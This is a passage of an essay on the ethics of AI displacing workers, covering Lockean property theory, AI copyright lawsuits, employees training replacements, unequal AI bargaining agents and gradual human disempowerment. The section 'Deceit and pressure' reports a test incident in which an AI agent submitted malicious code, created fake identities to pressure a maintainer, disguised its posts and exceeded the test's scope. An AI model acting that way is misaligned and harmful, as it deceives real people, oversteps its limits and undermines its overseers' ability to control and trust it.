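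Lambrecht replies that Moore's argument works only if people have no claim to use what others have created. People sometimes seem to have such a claim. For example, the US Olympic Committee's trademark restricted organisers who wanted to call their competition the "Gay Olympics" to help fight prejudice. Other words were available, but none would have made the same point.

Lambrecht also notices that Nozick compares owning land with a world where everyone is free to use the land, but compares owning an invention with a world where the invention doesn't exist. If we treated an AI model like land, we would compare owning it with a world where the model exists and anyone may use it. By that comparison, ownership would leave people who can't afford the model worse off.

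The driver, however, loses her job because the driving software exists and trucking companies use it, not because one company owns it. If the software were free to everyone, trucking companies would probably have adopted it sooner. This is a serious problem for Duncan, because the proviso is a condition on ownership. Duncan can answer that the proviso limits what people can earn by their labour, so any harm done by the labour of inventing counts too. The company claims its profits as the reward for its work, and one effect of that work was to end the driver's career. This answer has some force, but it makes the complaint more about the profits than about the software.

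Another objection is that the proviso protects access to resources, not demand for one's labour. Nozick explicitly excluded the harm a seller suffers when someone acquires materials, makes the same product and competes with him. If lost customers counted, a baker with better bread would owe something to the baker across the street. Duncan's condition covers only people who end up significantly worse off, but it would still include Ann, who lost her only income to a pear company. So the argument, if it works, applies to ordinary competition as well as to AI.

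Locke's words fit the narrower reading, since the things that must be "left in common" are things to work on. But he let people take things from the common because they had to work on them to live. In the early world he imagined, anyone with access to land could feed a family from it. The driver has no land and lives by selling her labour. A right to raw materials would therefore protect her much less than it protected the people Locke had in mind.

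### Mack's proviso and mass automation

The philosopher Eric Mack applies the condition to opportunities rather than resources. In *John Locke on Property* (2013), he argues that Locke cared less about how well off people were than about whether they could use their labour to make a living. On this reading, a system of private property must give each person at least as good a chance of doing so as they would have had before private property existed.

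*The Role of Nature in the Self-Ownership Proviso* (Rodgers 2021) explains Mack's own version. Mack starts from the idea that people own themselves, including their talents and energies. These are of little use to someone who can't apply them to the world, so nobody may use their property in a way that severely limits other people's ability to apply theirs. In an example based on one of Mack's, Adam owns a magic wand and uses it to send objects out of Zelda's reach whenever she is about to use them. Adam wrongs Zelda even though the wand is his and he never touches her.

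When applying the condition to a modern economy, Mack looks mainly at the jobs open to people. He presumes that markets meet the condition, but someone can rebut this by showing that her opportunities are strikingly narrower than a supporter of markets would predict for a person with her talents, energy and adaptability. He expects monopolies and cartels to be what narrows them.

AI does not seem to breach this condition in late 2026, because most displaced workers can find other work, even if it pays less. Under near-total automation, the answer depends on what the supporter of markets is assumed to know. A supporter who knew about the AI systems would predict few opportunities for anyone, so no one's opportunities could turn out strikingly narrower than predicted. The condition would then give people no protection when they most needed it. It seems more faithful to Mack to hold supporters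 to their usual promise that markets offer plenty of opportunities to anyone willing to adapt. If someone retrained twice and still couldn't find work that paid enough to live on, that promise would have failed her. Mass automation would then breach the condition even if every AI company had behaved honestly.

A generous income might not remedy this breach. Nozick allows owners to compensate people for a loss, but Mack's condition protects people's chance to use their abilities. Money would help with that only if the driver could use it to buy something to work with, such as a farm, a workshop or a small business.

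Adam is an imperfect model for an AI company, though. He moves things away from Zelda, while the company leaves the driver her truck and makes her customers a better offer. She can still drive, but nobody will pay her for it. Adam also acts alone, whereas thousands of owners together would narrow the driver's opportunities. Mack can accept this, because he thinks a person can have a claim against the market order as a whole. But such a claim would not by itself show what any one developer owed her.

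Rodgers accepts most of Mack's proviso but thinks it needs a comparison with what people could have done with their abilities in a world without property. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether anyone has disabled those abilities, and we might give some people a claim on the productive work of others. A translator of written texts could have done little with her skill before anyone could write, so on this view losing her trade would breach the proviso only if she had also lost the chance to support herself by other means. *The self-ownership proviso* (2018) rejects the foundation of Mack's view, arguing that self-ownership can't justify such a limit on other people's use of their property.

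### Nye's argument from left and right

Nye argues that one can defend helping displaced workers without first choosing between rival theories of property. He holds that Rawls's and Nozick's theories both imply a duty to take political action to raise these workers' living standards, for example through a basic income, better public education or higher minimum wages.

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Applied to AI, the argument is that displacement hurts the poorest workers most, so governments should raise their living standards. This supports helping a low-paid worker who loses her job, but it gives weaker support for helping a displaced translator who still earns more than a cleaner. The principle directs help to the people who have least, whatever made them poor, so it does not single out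 the displaced.

Nye also argues from a more moderate position, on which the state may force people to help when they can prevent enormous harm by making a trivial sacrifice. He imagines a selfish man walking past a pond where a child is drowning, and a bystander too far away to save the child. It seems fine for the bystander to threaten to ruin the man's $200 shoes if he doesn't wade in. The same reasoning could justify taxing high earners to keep displaced workers out of poverty.

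Libertarians are harder to persuade, and Nye gives them several arguments. One is that much present wealth originated in force or fraud, such as slavery and the theft of land from indigenous peoples, and that many workers at risk of destitution would be more secure if this had not happened. Another is that governments paid for much AI research with taxes. A strict libertarian must regard those taxes as theft and hold that the workers who paid them are owed restitution. But wealthy taxpayers would then be owed restitution too, and often more.

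In the last of these arguments, five shipwrecked people swim towards a desert island with plenty of coconuts. Bill lands first, claims the whole island, and lets the others ashore only if they agree to become his slaves. Nye draws a "Sufficiency Proviso" from this case. Under it, people whose wealth goes back to a first claim on resources that did not leave others enough to escape destitution must give those others what they need if they can easily do so.

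Nozick would agree about Bill, since he held that the owner of an island may not order a castaway back into the sea. But Nye's condition goes further than Nozick's, because it protects people from destitution even where they would have been just as poor without private property. Libertarians who keep Nozick's low baseline can reject Nye's condition. Those who accept it must help a driver who faces destitution, but need not help one who has moved to a worse job. Nye's case is therefore strongest for workers with nothing to fall back on, and it supports a general duty of political action rather than the special debt that Duncan thinks owners have.

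### Land, energy and chips

AI systems also need land, minerals, water and energy, and the proviso applies to these resources as directly as it did to Locke's farmers. A company that takes a site for a data centre leaves one fewer site for everyone else.

Oddly, a household that can't afford its power bill because data centres have bid up the price is not yet below Nozick's baseline, since nobody had electricity before there was property. A household that can't afford food or anywhere to live may be below it. Nozick thought rising prices would normally stop anyone buying up the whole supply of something people need. But his condition also limits owners who act independently of one another, so it could apply to data centre companies even if none of them held a monopoly.

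AI can also affect the price of land through what people spend. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a basic resource that people can consume directly or use to make the automated good. The total rent on land is

pS = (β/γ)(M − qX),

where p is the price of land and S its quantity. M is the total amount of the basic resource, q is the cost of each unit of the automated good, and X is the number of units. The ratio β/γ measures how much people value land relative to direct consumption of the basic resource.

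Suppose this ratio is 1, M is $100 million, and automated goods cost $40 million in total, so rents are $60 million. If AI halves the unit cost and people buy 50% more, the total cost falls to $30 million and rents rise to $70 million. If they instead buy three times as much, the total cost rises to $60 million and rents fall to $40 million. Cheaper AI therefore raises rents only if people spend less in total on automated goods.

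How much land a household can afford then depends on what it owns. With the same ratio, a household with average purchasing power before rents but no land can afford only half as much land as the average household. Song's model does not focus on wages, and it assumes that automated production uses no land. In reality, a displaced tenant might face both a lower wage and a higher rent, and data centres would add to the demand for land.

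Left-libertarians believe that people own themselves but have equal claims to natural resources. As Kogelmann and Ogden explain, many of them would let people take more than an equal share if they paid everyone else the competitive price for it. If a data centre's site and water were worth $20 million a year before anyone built on it, and the country had 20 million people, each would be entitled to about $1 a year. The payments would grow if AI made land and water more valuable, and people would get them whether or not they had lost a job. In *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, Spafford (2023) goes further, arguing that under the proviso nobody can own natural resources, because any claim to them leaves others worse off.

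Kogelmann and Ogden's own model supports weaker restrictions. In it, early owners improve their land, and over a long enough period this makes every household better off than if each had been limited to an equal share. This holds even if one household takes all the land at the start. But the households it shuts out are worse off at first, and a driver in her fifties who loses her job to AI may not live to see the gains.

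People make chips, unlike land, so Nozick would probably compare them to the researcher's drug more than to the water hole. But in *Locke, Meet Claude* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggests that firms with ever more of the world's scarce computing power may become "a Lockean concern". Locke also forbade people to take more than they could use before it spoiled, but Frazier expects companies to use nearly all their computing power, so the worry is less about waste than about whether scientists and other researchers can get enough. This scarcity may not last, according to Song's model. Even if the number of chips is fixed, their owners' rents can shrink to almost nothing as each chip does more, unless total capacity has a hard limit and demand stays high enough to reach it.

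Land matters most if AI takes over nearly all work. Workers could retreat to the AI-free zone Restrepo imagined only if they had enough land and energy of good enough quality. This is close to what Locke said an owner must leave for others.

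## Building a competitor from people's own work

The Lockean proviso concerns what a developer's property leaves for other people, but a translator may have a more direct complaint about what went into that property. CheapPears ruined Ann without using her apples to produce its pears. An AI system, however, learns to translate from existing human translations, some of which may be the translator's own. The competition defence requires the winner to have a just claim to whatever it used to make its product, so the translator can accept that competition is usually fair and still doubt that the developer met this condition.

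A translator might object that a developer used her work without asking her, didn't pay her, or used the work to take her clients. People usually make these objections together, but they can apply separately. If a university trained a plagiarism checker on her translations without telling or paying her, she would lose no clients. A developer could also pay her but train on her work without her consent. American songwriters are in a similar position, because once a songwriter has released a song, anyone may record a cover by paying a set royalty. And a developer that licensed every text it used could undercut her just as badly.

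The objection about consent is hard to assess, because publishing a text invites people to learn from it. Nobody needs a translator's permission to study how she handles puns and then do the same. Training involves copying the text, which reading doesn't, but it would be odd if a serious moral complaint depended on a temporary copy. It seems more relevant that in 2005 she could expect a few readers to learn from her, and perhaps one or two to become rivals, but not that a company would train a model on her work and that of thousands of others and sell the result to all her clients. This reply relies on competition, though, so it makes the objection about consent depend partly on the one about undercutting. A poet who doesn't want her work used for training, whatever the effect on her income, needs another argument, perhaps that authors should control what becomes of something so personal.

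It is unclear how much a developer should pay authors for training on their books. Suppose a developer trains on a million books and gains $1 billion from having them. The model would be just as good with any one book removed, so the developer can say that each book is worth almost nothing to it. But the developer would lose the $1 billion if it had none of the books, so the authors can say that each is worth $1,000 on average. If the developer paid each author only what it would lose without that author's book, it would get $1 billion worth of material for almost nothing. This is a reason for authors to bargain as a group, or for a general payment scheme. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety and the future of work, recommends one such scheme, royalties for training data.

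### Three cases and a report

In the United States, copying a whole book without permission is infringement unless the law excuses it. The main excuse is fair use, and judges weigh four factors to decide whether it applies: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's potential market or value. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", which roughly means that it serves a new purpose. Competition matters mainly under the fourth factor, and courts count only some losses. A scathing review that quotes a novel may ruin its sales, but courts ignore that loss because nobody reads the review as a substitute for the novel.

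In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. He considered it highly transformative, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their work. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not.

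The authors also argued that Claude would produce a flood of works that competed with theirs. Alsup replied that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original writing, not to protect authors from competition.

His ruling on piracy left Anthropic facing a trial over damages. The law allows up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so the maximum for 482,000 books would be more than $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), a judge approved the deal in July 2026, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books it covers.

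The settlement pays authors because Anthropic took pirated copies of their books, not because it trained on them. A novelist whose book the company bought second-hand and scanned gets nothing, although Claude may have learned as much from her book as from a pirated one and competes with her just as much.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge on the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Chhabria held that the nature of the works favoured the authors but that the other three factors favoured Meta, even though it had copied whole books. The Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025) noted that because the use was so transformative, the authors needed to win decisively on market harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but it would produce no more than about 50 words from any of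 them. They also claimed lost licence fees. Chhabria thought this argument was circular, since they had lost a fee only if Meta needed a licence, which was the question before the court.

Chhabria thought the authors had neglected a much better argument, which he called market dilution. A model trained on books lets people produce huge numbers of new books quickly and cheaply. Even if none of these copies anything, readers may buy them instead of books by human authors, who then have less reason to write. Chhabria expected this to hurt unknown novelists, who might never get noticed, more than famous ones, who might lose few readers. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a model can produce countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models*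 (2025) points out that these remarks were dicta, meaning they were not needed to decide the case and don't bind other judges.

The US Copyright Office had already backed the same theory in May 2025, in a pre-publication report on generative AI training. It warned that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human-written romances the AI was trained on, though it admitted that it was in uncharted territory. It also thought lost licence fees should count as market harm where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop, so it was more sympathetic than Chhabria to authors who wanted payment. Courts may follow the report but don't have to.

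In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the copier and the owner were direct rivals. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a rival search engine with AI. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Ross then hired a company to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments. The company used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. The finished product showed users only passages from judgments, which are free for anyone to use. Ross advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

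In February 2025, a district court held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. As Ballard Spahr (2025), another law firm, explains, the court found harm both to the market for legal research and to a potential market for AI training data, and held that the second harm was enough. That harm is close to the loss that Chhabria set aside as circular. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it an "ordinary copyright case". The headnotes showed some creativity, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to become a direct competitor.

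Some copyright experts think the courts gave Thomson Reuters too much protection. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found little in the district court's reasoning to distinguish Ross from Google Books or a plagiarism checker, where courts had allowed companies to copy whole works internally. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the appeals court misapplied merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. If a rule of law can be stated clearly in only a few ways, protecting one of them comes close to protecting the rule itself.

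Thomson Reuters could make all three of the translator's objections, since it had refused consent, received no payment from Ross and lost customers. But its editors wrote the headnotes, which the company has used to train its own AI search tool. If AI takes over the editors' work, this ruling will not help them, because copyright protects whoever owns the text. A translator is no better protected if her contracts give her clients the copyright in her work.

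### Appeals and pending cases

*Ross* was the first case on AI training and fair use to reach oral argument in a federal appeals court, as Jahner reported in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (2026). The court stressed that Ross's system was not generative, meaning it produced no new text. A group that represents rights holders nonetheless published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). As of early December 2026, no US appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use.

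No higher court reviewed Alsup's ruling on training. He refused Anthropic an early appeal in August 2025 (Merchant & Gould, *District Court Refuses To Certify Fair Use Decision For Early Appellate Review*, 2025), and the settlement then ended the dispute. The first payments, which were to cover about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of November 23, 2026, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

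In *Kadrey*, the authors asked in June 2026 for an early appeal on whether Meta could lawfully download pirated books for training. They did not challenge the finding that they lacked evidence of dilution. Chhabria refused in July, although he called the question difficult and thought Alsup had made a good point about it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). The authors are still suing Meta for allegedly uploading pirated books to other people while downloading them. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* lists a hearing on February 25, 2027.

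The next big ruling will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is handling more than a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI, including suits by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. Both sides have asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) counts 56 briefs from outsiders. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Justice Department urged the court in September to find that training is fair use, and that several other briefs directly attack the theory of market dilution.

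The plaintiffs in that case have lost one piece of evidence for dilution. In October, Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI's lawyers argued that its author had failed to disclose a conflict over funding. According to *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026), the author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to exclude the study. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright lawsuits that month.

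### Is market dilution a wrong?

Suppose readers buy 100,000 romance novels a month, spread over 1,000 titles by human authors, so each title sells 100 copies on average. AI then adds another 1,000 titles, none of which copies a sentence from the old ones. The new titles take a fifth of the sales, and the human authors' average falls to 80.

The best argument that dilution is just a market harm is that a thousand new human novelists could have had exactly the same effect, and nobody would have had a claim against them. Copyright covers an author's own expression and leaves genres, ideas and styles free for everyone to use. A novelist whose book was never in the training data loses the same 20 copies as one whose book was, so it is hard to see how copying either woman's book could have caused her lost sales.

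Supporters of the theory can answer that the wrong is the copying, and that dilution only weakens the excuse for it. Copying a whole book without permission is infringement unless the copier can prove an excuse. The law accepts fair use because some copying benefits the public without discouraging people from writing. If the copying leads to a product that makes writing unprofitable, much of the reason for excusing it disappears. The thousand new novelists need no excuse, because they copied nothing. On Cornell's account of competition, even a novelist whose book wasn't copied might have a complaint, since a company that gains by unlawful copying is breaking the rules that entitle it to compete.

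This is a good answer, but it covers only the sales that authors lose because of the copying. A developer might have built almost as good a romance writer from licensed texts and novels whose copyright has expired. If that system would have taken 15 of the 20 lost sales anyway, the copying caused each novelist to lose only five. It is also unclear whether dilution harms the public. Alsup could say that readers are better off if they enjoy the AI romances and pay less for them. Chhabria could reply that a new human novelist might have written something better if she had been able to earn a living while she learned.

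Legally, the case for counting dilution seems stronger than the case against it, because the statute refers to the effect on a work's market or value and not only to copies of the work. Morally, the theory adds less than it may seem to, because it gives an author a complaint about competition only if the developer copied her work without a good enough excuse. A developer that licensed everything could ruin just as many writers without facing this complaint, and it would often buy the licences from publishers, not from the writers.

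### Employees who train their replacement

An employee seems to have less to complain about than the translator, since she agreed to do the work and is paid for it. But besides using her past work, an employer that wants to automate her job may need her to explain unusual cases, label examples and correct the system's answers, even though she will lose her job if she does this well.

Joshua Gans and Peter Landry analyse this situation in a working paper from October 2026. Nordqvist (2026) describes their model in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma*. In the model, the worker can help with the training, hold back, or obstruct it while still doing her ordinary job. The employer can fire her, but would then lose the help it needs to finish the training. Dismissal is therefore a weak threat, and the employer may have to offer her something to get her cooperation.

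How much the employer must offer her depends on her "rent", which is what the job is worth to her above her best alternative. Suppose her job is worth $50,000 more to her than the next best one over all the years she expected to stay. She loses this when the training succeeds, so she has a reason to delay it. A pay rise is a poor remedy because she receives it only while the training lasts. Gans and Landry find that a firm relying on wages alone may settle for slower training. A bonus on completion works better. If it equals the rent she would have had without AI, $50,000 in this example, she no longer gains by delaying, and the employer doesn't have to pay her anything extra.

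She must also believe that she will get the money. Once the system can do her job, the employer no longer needs her and may be tempted to decide that she missed some condition, so a vague promise won't convince her. The model is theoretical, and Gans and Landry did not measure how often workers hold back. But the sums could easily be large. After a mass layoff like those in Pennsylvania, someone who had earned $50,000 a year might still be earning $12,500 a year less six years later.

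Workers may not know in advance whether they are training a replacement. *Incentives for Digital Twins* (Wu and Sundararajan, 2025) models workers who can invest in an "AI twin" that imitates how they work. The twin may help them do better work faster, but as it improves it may also replace them. A worker who agrees to train the twin as a helper has not clearly agreed to train it as a replacement.

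A contract with clear terms can settle much of the question. If it is fair for an employer to automate a job, and the employer offers the worker a year's notice and a $50,000 bonus to help train the system, she may be no worse off than if AI had never been developed. She could reasonably accept, and it would then be strange for her to complain that the system used what she had taught it. The agreement would count for much less if the employer had threatened to withhold severance pay it already owed her.

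Most employees signed their contracts before they could have foreseen that their work might be used to build a competitor to them. A clause that gives the employer everything they produce at work settles who owns it, but it is weak evidence that they agreed to this use. The bonus in Gans and Landry's model pays for cooperation that the employer still needs. An employer that already has ten years of someone's emails and recorded calls may be able to train the system without her cooperation, and would then have no reason to offer her a bonus, even though the system learns just as much from her. The translator who now corrects machine drafts also has little bargaining power. Her corrections could help train the next version, but if she refuses to make them, the agency can send the drafts to someone else.

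A contract also binds only the people who sign it. One experienced customer service agent might take the bonus and teach a system that replaces two hundred of her colleagues. If the system learned only from her, the colleagues have lost to a competitor much as Ann did. If it also learned from recordings of their calls, they can object that nobody asked or paid them for that use, even if the employer owns the recordings.

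## Being outmatched in bargaining, politics and conflict

CheapPears ruined Ann by selling pears to her customers, without ever dealing with her. The manufacturer's purchasing agent, by contrast, gains only if the supplier agrees to something. It asks her questions, makes her offers and tries to find out how low she will go. Unlike Ann, someone who loses in this way may have a complaint about how the winner treated her, as well as about what she lost.

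The gains and losses are different too. The entrant in the earlier example made goods more cheaply than the established sellers, so buyers gained $480 while the sellers lost $200. Haggling doesn't make anything cheaper to produce. Suppose the supplier would have accepted as little as $36,000 for the order she billed at $40,000, and the manufacturer would have paid up to $44,000. The deal is worth $8,000 to them together, and at $40,000 each gets half. If the agent talks her down by 3%, to $38,800, the manufacturer's share rises to $5,200 and hers falls to $2,800. The manufacturer's extra $1,200 comes entirely from her, and the 3% price cut costs her 30% of her gain from the sale.

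Mill could tell a disappointed competitor that the public benefited from the contest. But the public gets nothing from the supplier's $1,200 unless the manufacturer lowers its own prices. The manufacturer can still say that the supplier agreed to the price and was free to refuse it, so a lot depends on how the agent got her to agree.

### Agents of unequal strength

Zhu and colleagues measured how much money people lose when a weaker AI agent bargains for them. In a simulated market, they gave both agents a product's retail price, but gave only the seller's agent the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent the budget. They then compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side had a weaker model. Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more, while sellers with one got 9.5% less on average and 14% less in the worst pairing. On a $30,000 car,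 the average loss would be about $600 for the buyer or $2,850 for the seller.

Some agents lost their users' money through incompetence. In many of the cases where a buyer paid more than the list price, the seller's agent had asked early on what the buyer could afford. The buyer's agent told it, despite instructions to keep the budget secret unless it had to reveal it. The seller's agent then asked for a price close to that budget and got it. The seller's agent hadn't lied, but the user never decided to reveal her budget and might not know why she overpaid.

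No people took part in these simulations, so the results don't show whether someone with a weaker agent would notice. Some evidence comes from an office market that Anthropic set up, where the stronger agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and the weaker ones on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Participants later ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed-model run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the run with Opus and 11 the run with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Participants' fairness ratings also showed no clear difference between the two models.

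Perhaps some participants noticed a difference and didn't care, since they were trading ping-pong balls and old bikes with colleagues. A supplier would care more about $1,200. But someone who loses a little on every invoice may never notice a loss large enough to make her look for a better agent, whereas Ann knew that her customers had gone.

The participants also couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain aggressively. Sellers who did so got higher prices mainly because they had set higher asking prices, and buyers who did so paid no less. If that holds in real markets, the result will depend more on which model people can afford than on anything they do themselves.

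People have always bargained with unequal help, as when a rich litigant hires a better lawyer. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats it as an open question whether unequal agents are any worse than existing inequalities. It mentions proposals to provide everyone with a basic service and to issue credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. It also suggests that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. The supplier could never have paid a professional to negotiate a $40,000 invoice, so a cheap agent would give her help she has never had, though she didn't need that help when nobody haggled over her invoices.

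Better bargaining can also make the whole deal more valuable. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three, with help from a model that played these games better than people do. Depending on the game, it advised them, coached them or bargained on their behalf. The AI's proposals created more total gain for the group than those people wrote themselves. People who only got advice often changed or ignored it and went back to the trades people usually make, so much of the benefit came from letting the AI act alone.

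In the supplier's case, an agent might discover that she would accept a lower price if she were paid in ten days instead of sixty. If early payment is worth $1,500 to her and costs the manufacturer almost nothing, she ends up $300 better off than before, even at the lower price. An agent that works only for the manufacturer would look for such trades too, but try to keep most of the gain. So the complaint about bargaining is weaker than it looks from the figures for haggling over price alone, though it doesn't disappear.

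### Persuading voters

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models discuss political issues with people, using randomly assigned instructions. People's attitudes moved further under instructions that led the models to make more factual claims. An instruction to pack in facts may also change a model's tone, so the claims may not explain the whole difference. The researchers also checked the claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

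A party has little to complain about if it loses an election because its opponents persuaded people with better evidence, and it can usually use the same AI models. Equal access doesn't protect voters, who have their own interest in hearing the truth. If both parties use persuasive but inaccurate models, both will misinform voters. A campaign may do this without anyone lying, by testing several versions of a model and choosing the most persuasive one, which may also get more facts wrong.

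Once a campaign's staff know that it is misinforming voters, they can't credit its success to skill alone. On Cornell's account of competition, the losing party could also complain, much as POM complained about a juice label that misled shoppers. An election is supposed to let voters judge for themselves, so a campaign that knowingly misinforms them loses its excuse for harming its opponents.

### Deceit and pressure

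Defenders of competition have long excluded fraud and force, so their arguments don't justify winning by lying to people. In July 2026, an AI model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to win by lying to people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI had given it access to the real internet and switched off the filters that normally stop people using such models for cyberattacks.

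The agent decided to go through a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it submitted malicious code, researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

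This was the worst of several cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine runs out of 43, in ways that affected real people or organisations. AISI also found a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the same.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the agent turned to deception because it kept looking for ways to finish a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

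A kinder explanation is that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the scenario in a simulated setting. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. So it seems unlikely that the model did all this only because it thought it was in a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) counts alignment failures among the causes, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect the limits it had been given.

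The maintainer lost only some time but still has a complaint, because the agent lied to try to get the maintainer to approve something that no informed person would have approved. AISI is the obvious party to answer that complaint, since it gave the agent internet access without watching what it did there, and it accepts that its own choices partly made the behaviour possible. Anthropic also bears some responsibility because it trained the model.

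Most companies will never run a model under such conditions, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But the incident makes it harder for a manufacturer to excuse its agent's lies by saying it only told the agent to get the best price. If agents sometimes turn to deceit when an honest approach isn't working, the manufacturer can't assume that an innocent instruction will lead to honest conduct, and it has some responsibility to check.

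Many tactics fall between skill and deceit. Suppose the agent works out from the supplier's messages that she can't pay her staff on Friday without the manufacturer's money, and it waits until Thursday night to make a low offer. It doesn't lie or threaten her. A human buyer could do the same, and many people would think it shabby but not a violation of anyone's rights. But a human buyer has limited time and usually some sense of shame, whereas an agent could do this to ten thousand suppliers in one evening. Ordinary bargaining has fewer rules to limit the damage than Nagel's boxing match, perhaps because people's own limits used to make more rules unnecessary.

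### Losing influence without losing rights

People might also lose influence without anyone tricking or pressuring them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen to humanity as a whole, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

Their argument begins with why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. In the United States, household spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and around 60% of national income goes to workers. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money because somebody needs her work.

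AI could remove this need. A company that insists on human staff, or on having people approve every decision, will be slower and more expensive than competitors that don't, and will lose business to them. As people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer learn it and fewer companies teach it, which makes the machines harder to do without. Income then shifts from workers to the machines' owners.

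People's deliberate control also weakens. A train drivers' strike works because trains can't run without drivers. If AI drives the trains, the drivers keep their legal right to strike, but a strike no longer stops the trains. Citizens could lose leverage in a similar way. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less to fear from its citizens, so it has less reason to give them what they want.

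These losses could reinforce one another. People might vote to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them would have more and more money to spend on politics and public opinion. People might also turn to cultural pressure, but AI would increasingly produce the culture too. Eventually, they might be unable to command resources or influence what happens to them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction, and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

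They also describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which households spend 70. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, while household spending only doubles, to 140. People now direct just 14% of what the economy does, down from 70%. The rest might go to building more computing capacity for purposes that nobody cares about.

It is hard to say who would wrong whom in this story. Each company may lawfully buy software, and each customer may lawfully choose the cheaper product. Losing a share of influence isn't always a ground for complaint. When a country's population doubles, each vote counts for half as much, but the new citizens have as good a claim to a vote as the old ones. If influence passes to machines, or to the few people who own them, their claim to it is much less obvious. That seems to be a reason to object to the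 whole arrangement, but a weaker reason to object to one developer, unless that developer is large enough to change the arrangement by itself.

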